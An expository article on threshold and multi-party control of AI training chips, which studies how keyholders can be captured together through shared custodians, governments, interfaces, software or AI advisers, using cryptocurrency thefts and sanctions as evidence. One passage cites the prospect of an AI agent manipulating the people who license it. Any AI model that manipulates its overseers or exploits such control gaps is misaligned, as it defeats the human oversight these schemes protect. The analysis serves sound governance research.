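# Correlated capture and the independence of keyholders in multi-party control

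## How control by several keyholders works, and what capture means

Multi-party control requires several people or organizations to approve an action before it can go ahead. It is meant to keep one person's error, greed or malice from doing serious harm. Nuclear weapons carry locks that take more than one authorized person to open, and firms that store cryptocurrency for others similarly divide control of the keys. Since 2024, researchers have proposed the same safeguard for the computer chips that train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

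A keyholder is a person or body whose approval counts towards authorizing an action. The approval is usually a cryptographic signature, a short piece of data that only the owner of a secret key can produce and that any computer can check. Requiring several signatures protects the action on the assumption that keyholders are compromised one at a time, whether by pressure, bribery, legal orders or deception. If a single court order or stolen database could yield five signatures, requiring five is hardly safer than requiring one.

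### Authorizing and blocking

Under a threshold rule, written k-of-n, any k of the n keyholders can authorize the action together, but a smaller group cannot. Engineers can build this in two ways. In a multisignature scheme, each keyholder has a complete key, and the machine counts valid signatures. In threshold signing, each keyholder has a share of a single key, and any k of them can jointly compute a signature without anyone assembling the whole key. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two fields use each other's methods, ranks threshold signing as the most widely deployed blockchain use of multi-party computation, the branch of cryptography in which parties calculate something together while hiding their inputs from one another.

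If r of the n keyholders refuse, n − r remain willing to sign. The action fails when fewer than k remain, so the smallest number of refusals that stops it is n − k + 1. A group of keyholders whose refusal or loss stops the action is called a blocking set. Its members need not object to the action, because a signature is also missing when a keyholder has died, lost the key or dropped off the network.

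| Rule | Keyholders needed to authorize | Keyholders needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-9 | 1 | 9 |
| 3-of-9 | 3 | 7 |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 |
| 6-of-9 | 6 | 4 |
| 9-of-9 | 9 | 1 |

The number of keyholders needed to approve an action and the number needed to block it always add up to n + 1. Each extra signature required therefore raises the first number by one and lowers the second by one. Under a 9-of-9 rule, forcing through a forbidden action takes all nine keyholders, but a single keyholder can block a legitimate one. Under a 5-of-9 rule, either takes five.

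When any k of n keyholders can authorize an action, blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals. Under 5-of-9 that is five, because four refusals leave five willing keyholders, who can still authorize. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of international agreements that AI chips could enforce, gives the figure as n − k, which is one too few. The study's own example of three blocs under majority rule, where two must combine to block the third, fits n − k + 1.

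The harm from obstruction depends on what happens when the keyholders don't approve something. If the keyholders license individual training runs, refusal leaves some chips idle. If they sign changes to a set of safety rules, refusal keeps the older and perhaps laxer rules in force. And if permission lapses unless the keyholders renew it, refusal can shut everyone down.

### Capture and collusion

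Capture means gaining control of how a keyholder's key is used, whether by law, force, money, persuasion, deception or theft. The actor who gains this control is the capturer. Capture does not depend on the keyholder's state of mind. For example, a capturer might compel one keyholder to sign through a court order, deceive a second with a forged safety report, and steal a copy of a third's key without her knowledge. The capturer would then control all three signatures, but only the first keyholder would know that anything was wrong.

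Correlated capture occurs when the capture of one keyholder makes the capture of another more likely because both depend on the same thing. A law that compels one resident of a country to sign will usually reach the other residents too, whereas bribing one official may not make the next any cheaper to bribe. A capture point is a single government, employer, funder, supplier or group through which a capturer can gain every key that depends on it. A common cause is a single event that makes several keyholders fail at once, and it need not involve a capturer. For example, a fault in a popular signing device can disable five keys at the same time and block an action that nobody opposed.

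In collusion, keyholders agree among themselves to use their keys against the purpose of the arrangement, without any outsider having to influence them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how states could do this. If a major state lacks the votes to block new rules alone, the others could combine to throttle the type of chip or AI model it mainly uses, perhaps to force it to share its technology. This is collusion because each member of the coalition chooses to take part. The paper also considers dividing a state's votes among several independent representatives, but predicts that the state would have an incentive to make them vote as a bloc. That would be capture, because one government would decide for several nominal keyholders.

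Keyholders in different countries with different paymasters are harder for an outsider to capture, but the spread does little by itself against keyholders who all stand to profit from the same misuse. Cryptography doesn't help with either problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that multi-party computation assumes the parties do not collude, or at least that the number colluding stays within a limit set by the protocol. Fewer than k shares are useless, but k shares work whether their holders are honest or corrupt.

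Unanimity does not prove that keyholders are independent or that they aren't. Nine independent people who read the same sound evidence will often make the same decision, and their signatures look the same as those of nine captured or colluding keyholders.

### Proposals for AI chips

The proposal to put AI computing under this kind of control goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues. They suggest modifying AI chips so that they begin processing only when all parties have signed the workload. Within one country, the parties might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Their precedent is the permissive action link, the lock on nuclear weapons that requires several authorized people to open it. They call the scheme speculative and think only extreme scenarios might justify it.

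Sastry and colleagues also see two difficulties with multi-party control. First, vetoes spread power by preventing anyone from starting a risky training run alone, but they also give enormous power to each party that holds one, and they have a record of blocking the progress they were meant to serve. Second, keyholders have to know enough about a run to judge it, while the developer may have good reasons to keep the details secret. Sastry and colleagues would carefully limit what is disclosed and perhaps use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Limiting disclosure increases the risk of capture, because if all keyholders judge from the same short summary, one false summary may deceive them all.

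Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, includes multi-party control in a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a non-proliferation treaty for advanced chips, and compares this control to distributing a veto. Under the agreement, multi-party control would also discourage smuggling, since diverted chips would be useless for a large training run without every party's approval.

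*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could enforce such rules. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a tamper-proof enclosure containing an AI chip and a second processor that checks what goes in and out. That processor could require an operating licence, a signed permission with an expiry date, before a very large training run or before any use. The expiry date makes the licence an off-switch, because withholding a renewal stops the use it permits. The chip's owner controls which messages reach the chip, and so can block a command to stop, but cannot forge a renewal.

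Petrie and colleagues leave open who must sign a licence. It might need the signature of any one government in a set, of a majority, or of all. This choice determines how many governments a capturer must control. If any one of nine governments can license a chip, a capturer needs one of them to run it and all nine to shut it down. If all nine must sign, a capturer needs all nine to run the chip but only one to shut it down.

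In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the part of the same project that deals with international agreements, the signatures cover the rules inside the chips. All approvers, probably a few major states or blocs, must sign any change, and each version of the rules expires after a period such as three months. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips could hold the others hostage by refusing to sign and letting their chips lock down. The suggested remedy is to let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version. But with a low threshold, a few approvers could secretly extend the old rules after all had agreed on stricter ones, and keep using the old rules in some of their own data centres. One possible fix is to keep each approver's key in a device that stamps a serial number on everything it signs, so that conflicting approvals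 become impossible. The details still need research.

A separate threshold governs changes to the list of keyholders. Dalrymple (2025), who originated the flexHEG concept, asks in the talk *flexHEG* for "a quorum to change the quorum", so that a scheme that starts with one state could later add others without new hardware. This flexibility is useful, but anyone who captures that quorum can replace the remaining keyholders. Its threshold therefore deserves at least as much care as the one for everyday approvals.

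The most concrete recent plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would get 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The rest of the equity would go to other countries and investors.

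Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could pass them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to aim for in its training, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States could not pass these alone, but it could block them, as could any four founders. The draft treaty at the end of the plan keeps the two-thirds vote but omits the founders' separate consent. Under that wording, the United States would need only about another 15% of the votes, from whichever countries were easiest to win over.

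A different threshold applies to control of the trained model. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and give each founder a part. Decryption would need two thirds of the founders. Here the United States is one keyholder among nine, and six others could open the weights without it. The leaders of all founding members would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Both measures are meant to guard against the United States seizing the project. If each founder could use the switches alone, stopping would follow a 1-of-9 rule, and someone who wanted to halt everything would need to capture only one government.

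Forethought describes the plan as work in progress, and its author is sure that many of the specifics are wrong. Five of the nine founders belong to the Five Eyes, and the plan includes them partly because they have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. Those ties make cooperation easier, but they are also a reason to doubt that their five signatures would reflect five separate judgements.

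### How far the proposals have got

Multi-party control of AI chips is still only a proposal. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorted 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to use. Multi-party cryptographic control of training runs received the lowest of the four ratings, "speculative", and Ansari found no prototype. Open questions include how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not respond, how much delay approval would add, and who should choose the signatories. Correlated capture largely concerns the last question, which better chips would not resolve.

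The signing technology is more mature than the secure hardware, and cryptocurrency firms already use it commercially. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post from about the beginning of 2026, reports that an early flexHEG prototype was demonstrated successfully in November 2024, but that no flexHEG project was active when the post was written. It estimates that fully tamper-proof hardware would be widely deployed around 2032 to 2037, given ample money and the cooperation of chip makers.

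Work from later in 2026 gives no reason to raise Ansari's rating. In July, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Four include approval by an authority before training and four include kill switches, but signing by several parties is not one of the paper's categories. In August, *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) presented a mathematical model in which the people affected by an AI agent decide, through contributions for and against, whether it receives a signed licence for computing power. The model assumes that the holder of the signing key, for example a group of representatives with a threshold, can be trusted, and it also assumes resistance to collusion. The paper identifies the central open problem as the AI agent manipulating the voters, which means that a system under multi-party control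 may itself capture the people who control it.

### An example panel

In an invented example, a panel of nine keyholders, A to I, licenses very large AI training runs under a 5-of-9 rule. Each member has a different employer. One foundation funds D, E, G and H, and the other five have separate funders. Each member stores their key with one of two custody services, firms that sign when the keyholder tells them to.

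| Keyholder | Country | Employer | Funder | Custody service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | United States | Own | Separate | X |
| B | United States | Own | Separate | X |
| C | United States | Own | Separate | Y |
| D | United States | Own | Shared foundation | X |
| E | United States | Own | Shared foundation | X |
| F | United Kingdom | Own | Separate | Y |
| G | United Kingdom | Own | Shared foundation | X |
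| H | Switzerland | Own | Shared foundation | Y |
| I | India | Own | Separate | X |

"Own" means that no other member of the panel works for the same employer, and "separate" that no other member has the same funder.

The panel looks well spread, with nine employers, six funders and four countries. A capturer who wants to get a forbidden training run approved or stop a legitimate one would need five separate captures to do either, but only if each row of the table is a separate obstacle.

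## Keyholders who share an employer, an owner or equipment

The nine members of the example panel work for nine different employers, but six of them (A, B, D, E, G and I) store their keys with custody service X, a supplier that nobody appointed as a keyholder. Whoever takes control of X can produce six signatures, one more than the panel needs, without approaching any member. X could also stop any training run by failing to sign, because the other three members cannot provide the five signatures required.

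Cryptocurrency has the best record of such failures. Thresholds there are often public, a public ledger records where stolen money goes, and firms that lose their customers' funds usually have to explain how. The five cases below are all disasters, so they can show how several keys are compromised at once but not how often this happens.

### One administrator with access to many keys

Sky Mavis created the Ronin blockchain for its video game Axie Infinity. A bridge, which locks assets on one blockchain and releases matching assets on another, connected Ronin to the Ethereum network. Nine validators, computers that confirm transactions, held the bridge's keys, and signatures from any five could release money. In March 2022 an attacker obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC (a token pegged to the dollar), according to Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*. Trend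 Micro's *Hacker Steals Over $600M in Crypto From Axie Infinity's Ronin Network* (2022) puts the value at about $625 million.

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. The attacker deceived one of its employees, used that employee's access to enter the company's systems, and gained control of all four. The threshold was five, and the fifth signature came from Axie DAO, a separate organization. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, Axie DAO had allowed it to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so three months later the attacker could produce all five signatures by capturing Sky Mavis alone.

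That March, Sky Mavis could sign with five of the nine keys, including Axie DAO's. A list of owners would not have shown this, because Axie DAO was legally independent of Sky Mavis. It would have been more useful to check who could sign with each key. The theft itself raised no alarm because the signatures were valid, and Sky Mavis learned of it six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

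Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) blamed the breach on a "small validator set", and Ronin later planned to expand to 21 validators and eventually to more than 100. This diagnosis is only partly right. Extra validators help if other organizations run them and the threshold rises with their number, but if Sky Mavis could still sign for enough of them to meet the threshold, an attacker would still need to break into only one company.

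As an emergency measure, the company raised the threshold from five to eight. If Sky Mavis had kept its access to the same five keys and the other four validators had been independent, an attacker would then have needed four captures, one for the five linked keys and three for three of the others. But any two missing signatures would have frozen the bridge. Sky Mavis had originally chosen five because some validators failed to keep up with the chain, so a freeze was a real risk.

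A similar failure occurred in June 2026 with no outside organization involved. Humanity Protocol (2026), the issuer of a token called H, reported that an attacker had stolen three of the six keys to one of its wallets and three of the five keys to another, enough to meet each wallet's threshold. In Crypto News Australia's *Humanity Protocol Hack Drains $36M After Compromised Laptop Exposes Bridge Controls*, its founder said the company had meant to divide the keys among four people but suspected that someone had accidentally backed up several to the same device. According to the company's forensic report, summarized in The Defiant's *Humanity Protocol Traces $36M Hack to Single Malware-Infected Machine*, that machine held all six stolen wallet keys and a separate administrative key. The Defiant gives an estimated loss of $36 million.

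Quantstamp's *Investigation Summary* (2026), by a security firm that Humanity Protocol hired, also traces the whole theft to keys taken from one machine, which belonged to a director. But it attributes the Ethereum part of the theft to a single stolen account key rather than three wallet keys. By 11 June, Quantstamp had found more than $21 million in ether at the attacker's addresses and was still counting the proceeds on the second blockchain.

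According to Humanity Protocol, the attacker stole the three original keys to the six-key wallet. The company had added the other three in July 2025, but they gave no protection because any three keys met the signing threshold. Under a 4-of-6 rule, the same theft would have left the attacker one signature short.

### Why one developer ends up running every server

Involving several organizations in holding a key is slow, so a developer may instead split the key among machines rented from several cloud providers. The providers are separate companies, but the developer has administrative control over every machine, so anyone who steals the developer's login details can collect all the pieces. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem.

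The straightforward solution is to have other organizations run some of the servers, but Dauterman and colleagues found that this took even large firms a lot of work. Meta at first needed months to bring each new advertiser into a joint computation. The nonprofit Internet Security Research Group, which runs the second server for other organizations' private statistics, had to debug and test across organizations with no common release process. The custody firms in the survey avoided this coordination by running everything themselves. A single company installs and maintains all the devices that hold parts of a customer's key, and the customer cannot check that the key is really split. If services X and Y work this way, the panel's members must trust each firm's word that it has split the key.

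Dauterman and colleagues propose a way for users to audit the developer. Each server, except perhaps one that the developer runs, has secure hardware that isolates a program and can prove to outsiders which program is running. The hardware also logs every version it has run, and the developer can add to this log but not erase it. A user can detect a secret change by comparing the servers' reports, as long as enough of the servers are honest. The servers should use different makes of secure hardware, because researchers have repeatedly broken into individual designs such as Intel's SGX. In a prototype, the protections raised the time to produce one share of a signature from 10.2 to 15.8 milliseconds, which hardly matters to a panel that approves a few training runs a year.

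This is a partial remedy. Few companies make secure hardware, so some servers in a large group will have to share a design and may be compromised together. The audit shows only that the servers are running the published program, and an error in that program affects all of them. If the developer is the attacker, users will see that she has issued an update but may not find the backdoor hidden in it. For highly sensitive uses, the paper suggests that developers might give up the ability to issue updates, though they would then be unable to fix mistakes.

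### One controller behind several nodes

Multichain, another bridge, had one controller where its customers expected many. The Fantom Foundation, a customer, sued after losing assets there. In the Singapore High Court's *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), the foundation maintained that the terms of use had promised nodes "incapable of one-person control". (A node here is a server that holds part of a shared key.)

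Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive from his home on 21 May 2023. His colleagues contacted the node operators and learned that their access no longer worked. According to the team's statement in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun's Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023), all the servers ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account, and nobody else on the team could log in.

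On 7 July, someone moved assets worth more than $127 million out of the bridge. About $107 million more followed on 9 and 10 July, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*. The team attributed the first transfer to an unknown party. It said the chief executive's sister made the second to preserve the assets, and that police then arrested her too.

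Multichain never appeared in court, so this history went untested. The judgment mostly repeats the claimant's account, and the judge expressly made no finding on its merits. But the team also said in its own statement that one person controlled the servers, which is the central point.

His arrest also left the nominal operators unable to run the bridge or to stop anyone who had the account, though keyholders are supposed to be able to do both. Asking who administered and paid for each server would have exposed the arrangement, provided somebody had the right to see the answer.

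### Signers who check the same false display

In February 2025, attackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blames North Korea. The money was in a wallet that needed at least three signers, but the attackers did not need to steal a key. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how they deceived the signers, who reviewed transactions on a web page from Safe Wallet, a popular supplier of multisignature software. The attackers altered that page through the computer of one of the supplier's developers. The signers saw a routine internal transfer, but the data they signed handed over control of the wallet.

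Investigators from the security firm Sygnia found no break-in at Bybit itself, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Several authorized people at the exchange each held a key and looked at the transaction before signing. They all viewed it through the same web page, so more signers using that page would not have added protection.

Someone who looked closely at the raw data could have noticed the substitution, but the data was code that a person could easily mistake for the usual kind. Rivas and colleagues recommend signing devices that display a transaction's content independently of the user's computer. They also suggest a simpler wallet that can only make ordinary transfers, and an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed rules.

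The number of signers who need an independent view depends on the threshold. If all nine members of the example panel receive a false description of a training run, a blocking set of five must discover the deception to stop the run by refusal alone. One member who discovers it is enough only if the procedure gives her time to warn the others and they listen.

In September 2026 a shared fault defeated a much larger group, the 15 signers of Liquid, a network linked to Bitcoin. Any 11 of them could release its bitcoin. An attacker used an error in the software that Liquid's computers used to check transactions to create nearly 4,000 units of Liquid's own currency from nothing, then exchanged them for real bitcoin. CertiK's *Liquid Network Incident Analysis* (2026) values the units at $318.7 million.

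Each signer checked that the attacker had given up the right amount of Liquid's currency and that the bitcoin was going to an approved address. Both checks passed, and all the keys remained secure. Narula (2026) writes in *liquid hack* that even 10,000 or 100,000 signers would not have meaningfully helped, though this is an early account that warns of possible mistakes. Some computers in the network apparently ran an older version of the software without the error. This accidental variety split the network in two when the computers disagreed about the fraudulent transaction, but it did not prevent the payout.

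A different kind of check might have stopped the withdrawal. It went through a service called SideSwap, which forwarded almost all of the network's bitcoin without question and later accepted that it should have checked the size, speed and origin of withdrawals. The attackers, who presented themselves as well-meaning hackers, had returned 3,400 bitcoin by 7 September, but about 600 were still missing on 18 September.

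| Case | Rule on paper | What the keyholders shared | Separate captures needed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5-of-9 | One company's systems, with a leftover permission | 1 | About $625 million |
| Multichain, 2023 | Nodes "incapable of one-person control" | One executive's cloud account | 1 | Over $127 million, besides about $107 million reportedly moved by his sister |
| Bybit, 2025 | At least 3 signers | One signing interface | 1, at the supplier | About $1.5 billion |
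| Humanity Protocol, June 2026 | 3-of-6 and 3-of-5 | One computer | 1 | About $36 million |
| Liquid, September 2026 | 11-of-15 | One program for checking transactions | 0; one software error was enough | About $319 million, most of it returned |

### Dividing the work among suppliers

The example panel cannot solve its custody problem by moving members from X to Y, because any split of nine keys between two services leaves at least five with one of them. A capturer would need two services if the panel used three services with three members at each, and three if it used five services with no more than two members at any of them.

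Raising the threshold to 7 of 9 instead would stop service X from authorizing a run with its six keys. But three refusals would then be enough to block a run, so service Y could block one with its three keys.

These counts also assume that the services are separate. If all five services bought the same signing device, a flaw in it could expose all nine keys. The AI chips that enforce the panel's decisions raise the same problem, because a licence signed by five honest keyholders offers little protection if the chip's maker has built in a way around it.

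Aarne and Petrie discuss this problem in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (2025), a study of international agreements on AI chips. States may suspect one another of hiding weaknesses in a shared design, just as people have speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One answer is for each rival bloc to build its own version of the critical parts. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through two security processors, one designed and made by each bloc, and the device could lock itself if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless without a matching one in the other.

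The part that compares the two outputs still needs an enclosure that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. They hope duplication would add only modestly to the cost of a chip, for example by raising the security overhead from 5% to 10%. The scheme works best with two blocs whose members trust each other.

A country outside both blocs can rely on the design only if the blocs do not collude. In the example panel, India's keyholder might accept a chip that neither Washington nor Beijing could unlock alone, but would have no defence if the two agreed to unlock it together. Duplication also amounts to a 2-of-2 rule, so cheating requires both processors, but a fault or sabotage in either can lock the chip. Both processors also follow the same specification, so a mistake in it would pass both checks, much as the false currency passed every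 signer's check at Liquid.

Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the protective enclosure for the other's chips, so that each has a reason to make it strong. They would not extend this to the security processor. A bloc that built its rival's processor could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and later use the flaw to restrict the rival's chips.

### Keyholders who consult the same AI model

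Members of a licensing panel would have long technical documents to read, and many would probably ask an AI model to help. If all nine used the same model, they would all depend on it, as the signers at Bybit depended on Safe Wallet's page. A safety report written to mislead that model could mislead the whole panel. The company running the model could also alter the model's advice, which would make the company a capture point even though it held no key.

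Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, so using several of them helps less than it might seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

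*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend. Models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Both papers date from the first half of 2025 and tested models much weaker than today's. They are good evidence that errors overlap across companies, but not of how much they overlap now.

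The 60% figure applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that two advisers will fail together. Two very accurate models could share most of their errors and still rarely mislead anyone at the same time. But nobody wrote the test questions to deceive the models, whereas a developer seeking approval for a dangerous run could test versions of a false report on several models and submit one that fooled them all.

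Neither paper measured human approvers, who can question the developer, inspect a data centre or draw on experience that no model has. Approvers lose those advantages if they simply follow a model's recommendation. A panel would probably gain more if its members reached a provisional judgement before consulting any model than if each had to use a different one.

### Two approvals inside one company

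An AI company can also require two of its own employees to approve a sensitive action, such as copying a model's weights or switching off a safeguard. This protects the company from a rogue employee, who would have to recruit, deceive or rob a colleague to get the second approval.

Requiring two employees to approve an action does not protect anyone from the company that employs them. Management can order both to approve, replace one who refuses, or have engineers remove the second approval from the software. The two employees may be separate obstacles to an outside thief, but they are at most one obstacle to their employer. The second signature can restrain the company only if it comes from someone the company cannot dismiss, using a key on equipment the company does not run.

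## Keyholders who answer to the same government

Five of the nine keyholders on the example panel, A to E, are in the United States. That is just enough to authorize a training run or to block one, so a government that could direct all five would control the panel. How easily the government could do this depends on what the law lets it do to the keyholders, and forbidding them to sign is usually much easier than forcing them to.

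### How a state reaches a keyholder

The panel's table lists one country for each keyholder, but several states may have power over the same person. For example, H is listed under Switzerland, but she might also hold an American passport, keep her signing device in a London vault and have a brother in Mumbai.

Sanctions are the broadest way to forbid a signature. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) lists whom US sanctions mainly bind: citizens and permanent residents, anyone in the country, and companies incorporated there, including their foreign branches. If the Treasury sanctioned an AI developer, approving its training run would probably count as a forbidden service. The decision would bind keyholders A through E, and H too if she were American.

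Other powers vary more from law to law. The table gives one example for each route. Apart from the mentions of sanctions, each entry describes the law or order named in its row.

| Route | Example | Force a signature | Forbid one | Take a key | Impose secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | China's National Intelligence Law (2017) | Yes, on a broad reading | Yes, on a broad reading; also by sanctions | Yes, on a broad reading | Yes |
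| Residence | UK Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act (2000) | No | By sanctions | Decryption keys only | Yes |
| Place of incorporation | US All Writs Act (1789) | Tried in 2016, never settled | By sanctions | Raised in 2016, not tried | Not in that case |
| Location of the key | US Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 41, on search warrants | No | Only by removing the key | Yes | For a time |
| Supplier's home country | US Stored Communications Act (1986) | No | By sanctions on the customer | Yes, from the supplier | Yes |
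| Family or assets | US Executive Order 14203 (2025) | By pressure | By pressure | No | No |
| Treaty | US–UK mutual legal assistance treaty (1994) | No | No | Yes, through a search by the other state | Yes, on request |

The Chinese law obliges citizens and organizations to assist intelligence work and keep it secret, a duty broad enough to cover almost anything a keyholder does. The narrower British Act lets police demand a key that unlocks encrypted data but exempts keys used only for signing. That exemption would cover F's and G's panel keys as long as they used them only to sign.

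The closest thing to a forced signature is a 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI. That February, a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, and to sign it so that the phone would accept it. Apple fought the order, and prosecutors pointed out in a filing that they could have asked for the signing key instead. The government dropped the case in March after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether a judge can compel such a signature.

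In 2013, a court ordered Lavabit, a small American email provider, to give the government its encryption keys and forbade its founder to tell his customers. He eventually complied and closed the service. If custody service X received a similar order, six members of the panel might not learn that someone else could sign for them. If X closed in protest, the panel could not approve anything.

Executive Order 14203 pressures officials of the International Criminal Court with sanctions that freeze their assets in the United States and bar them and their close relatives from entering the country. A state could threaten a keyholder with the same treatment without having any authority over her key. It could also pressure her through her employer if the employer needs something from the state, such as a security clearance for her.

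Treaties extend these powers across borders. Under the 1994 treaty, American prosecutors can ask British police to search for evidence, and the British side can keep the request confidential. This makes F and G, who are in Britain, a weaker check on an American investigation than they would be without the treaty. They are still more independent of the American government than keyholders in the United States, because Britain can refuse a request that would harm its security or other essential interests.

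### Tornado Cash

The best evidence of many firms yielding to one government comes from the Ethereum blockchain. Tornado Cash is a program on Ethereum that pools people's deposits so that observers cannot match them to later withdrawals. The thieves who robbed the Ronin bridge used it to hide the stolen funds, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025). On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned Tornado Cash, alleging that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it. Nobody could switch the program off, so the sanctions could work only through the people who used it or processed its transactions.

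From September 2022, three kinds of participant processed most Ethereum transactions. Builders choose transactions and assemble them into blocks. Relays check the blocks and pass them on. Every 12 seconds, a randomly chosen proposer signs one of the blocks on offer without seeing its contents. A builder can leave out Tornado Cash transactions, a relay can reject blocks that contain them, and a proposer can deal only with relays that reject such blocks.

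The first measurements counted the blocks that came through relays whose stated policy was to follow the sanctions. The share of these blocks passed half in October 2022, according to MEV Watch figures reported by The Defiant. It reached 80% in November and later fell to 27%, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*.

A relay's declared policy is only a rough guide to what it does. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues, 2023) examined the blocks and found that every relay with a declared policy of complying with sanctions had let some sanctioned transactions through, though far fewer than the other relays. *SoK* (2022), a survey of ways to limit profiteering from the order of transactions, found that only one relay, run by the company Flashbots, had excluded all sanctioned transactions by early November 2022. Even Flashbots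 missed some of the addresses that OFAC added to its list on 8 November.

In *Blockchain Censorship* (2024), Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues inferred each participant's behaviour from its blocks. They collected 3.7 million blocks produced up to February 2024, of which 1.89% contained Tornado Cash deposits or withdrawals. A participant that ignored the sanctions on Tornado Cash should come close to that rate, so they looked for rates too low to be explained by chance. Four of 11 relays had such low rates. Tornado Cash appeared in about 0.1% of the blocks that Flashbots relayed, compared with 2.7% at Ultra Sound, the second-largest relay.

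Wahrstätter and colleagues put the share of blocks made by participants who excluded these transactions at 46% in their abstract and at least 56% as of February 2024 in their introduction. Both figures cover builders and proposers as well as relays, so neither is directly comparable with the 27%.

Tornado Cash transactions still went through even when most participants refused them. A user needed only one willing builder, relay and proposer, and got a new chance every 12 seconds. If 80% of blocks exclude a transaction, it waits five blocks on average, or one minute. Wahrstätter and colleagues found that in November 2022 Tornado Cash transactions took 29.3 seconds on average, against 8.7 seconds for others offering similar fees. *Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism* (Boss and Bodó, 2025) likewise concludes that partial enforcement cannot remove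 sanctioned transactions from the network.

The same pressure that delayed Tornado Cash users by seconds would stop a training run completely if it led seven of a licensing panel's nine members to refuse. The other two could not approve the run, however long the developer waited.

### Why the firms complied

It was never clear that the law required builders or relays to exclude anything. Wahrstätter and colleagues suggest that a firm might have done so anyway to reduce its legal risk, to look responsible to investors, or to avoid helping criminals. The refusals therefore show what a government can obtain without directly ordering any firm to act, but not how much of the effect came from fear of the law.

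A US court decision on 17 August 2023, which upheld the sanctions on Tornado Cash, provides better evidence on that point. Brownworth and colleagues found that builders responsible for 89% of blocks began to exclude Tornado Cash transactions towards the end of that month. Nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the large builders still processed then went through one of them, Titan Builder, which had made about 11% of blocks since it started. The ruling thus acted as a common cause, changing the behaviour of several competing firms at once.

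Proposers, however, barely reacted, including those based in the United States. The two largest, which together proposed about 40% of blocks, kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions throughout, even though those blocks paid 15% to 23% less in priority fees. Brownworth and colleagues attributed this to principle. They could not see where most participants were based, so they measured cooperation with the sanctions rather than compliance by people legally bound by them. Still, the contrast between builders and proposers suggests that a shared government does not make everyone act alike while the law is vague. Five American keyholders might well respond differently to an ambiguous sanctions notice but all comply with a clear court ruling.

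A US appeals court overturned the sanctions in November 2024, and OFAC took Tornado Cash off its list on 21 March 2025. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, tracked its use until June 2025. Ethereum users made more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions. Weekly activity settled in the low hundreds after they were imposed and stayed there after they were lifted. These figures cover users, not builders or relays, but they suggest that lifting a legal threat may not undo its effects.

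Some relays still filter transactions, since OFAC's list contains many other addresses. On 24 November 2026, MEV Watch attributed about 16% of relay deliveries to relays it labels as filtering. The figure is approximate because MEV Watch assigns the labels by hand and does not inspect individual blocks. On the same day, a single builder, Titan, made 53% of blocks. At that share, a government that persuaded Titan to exclude a transaction would keep it out of more than half of blocks.

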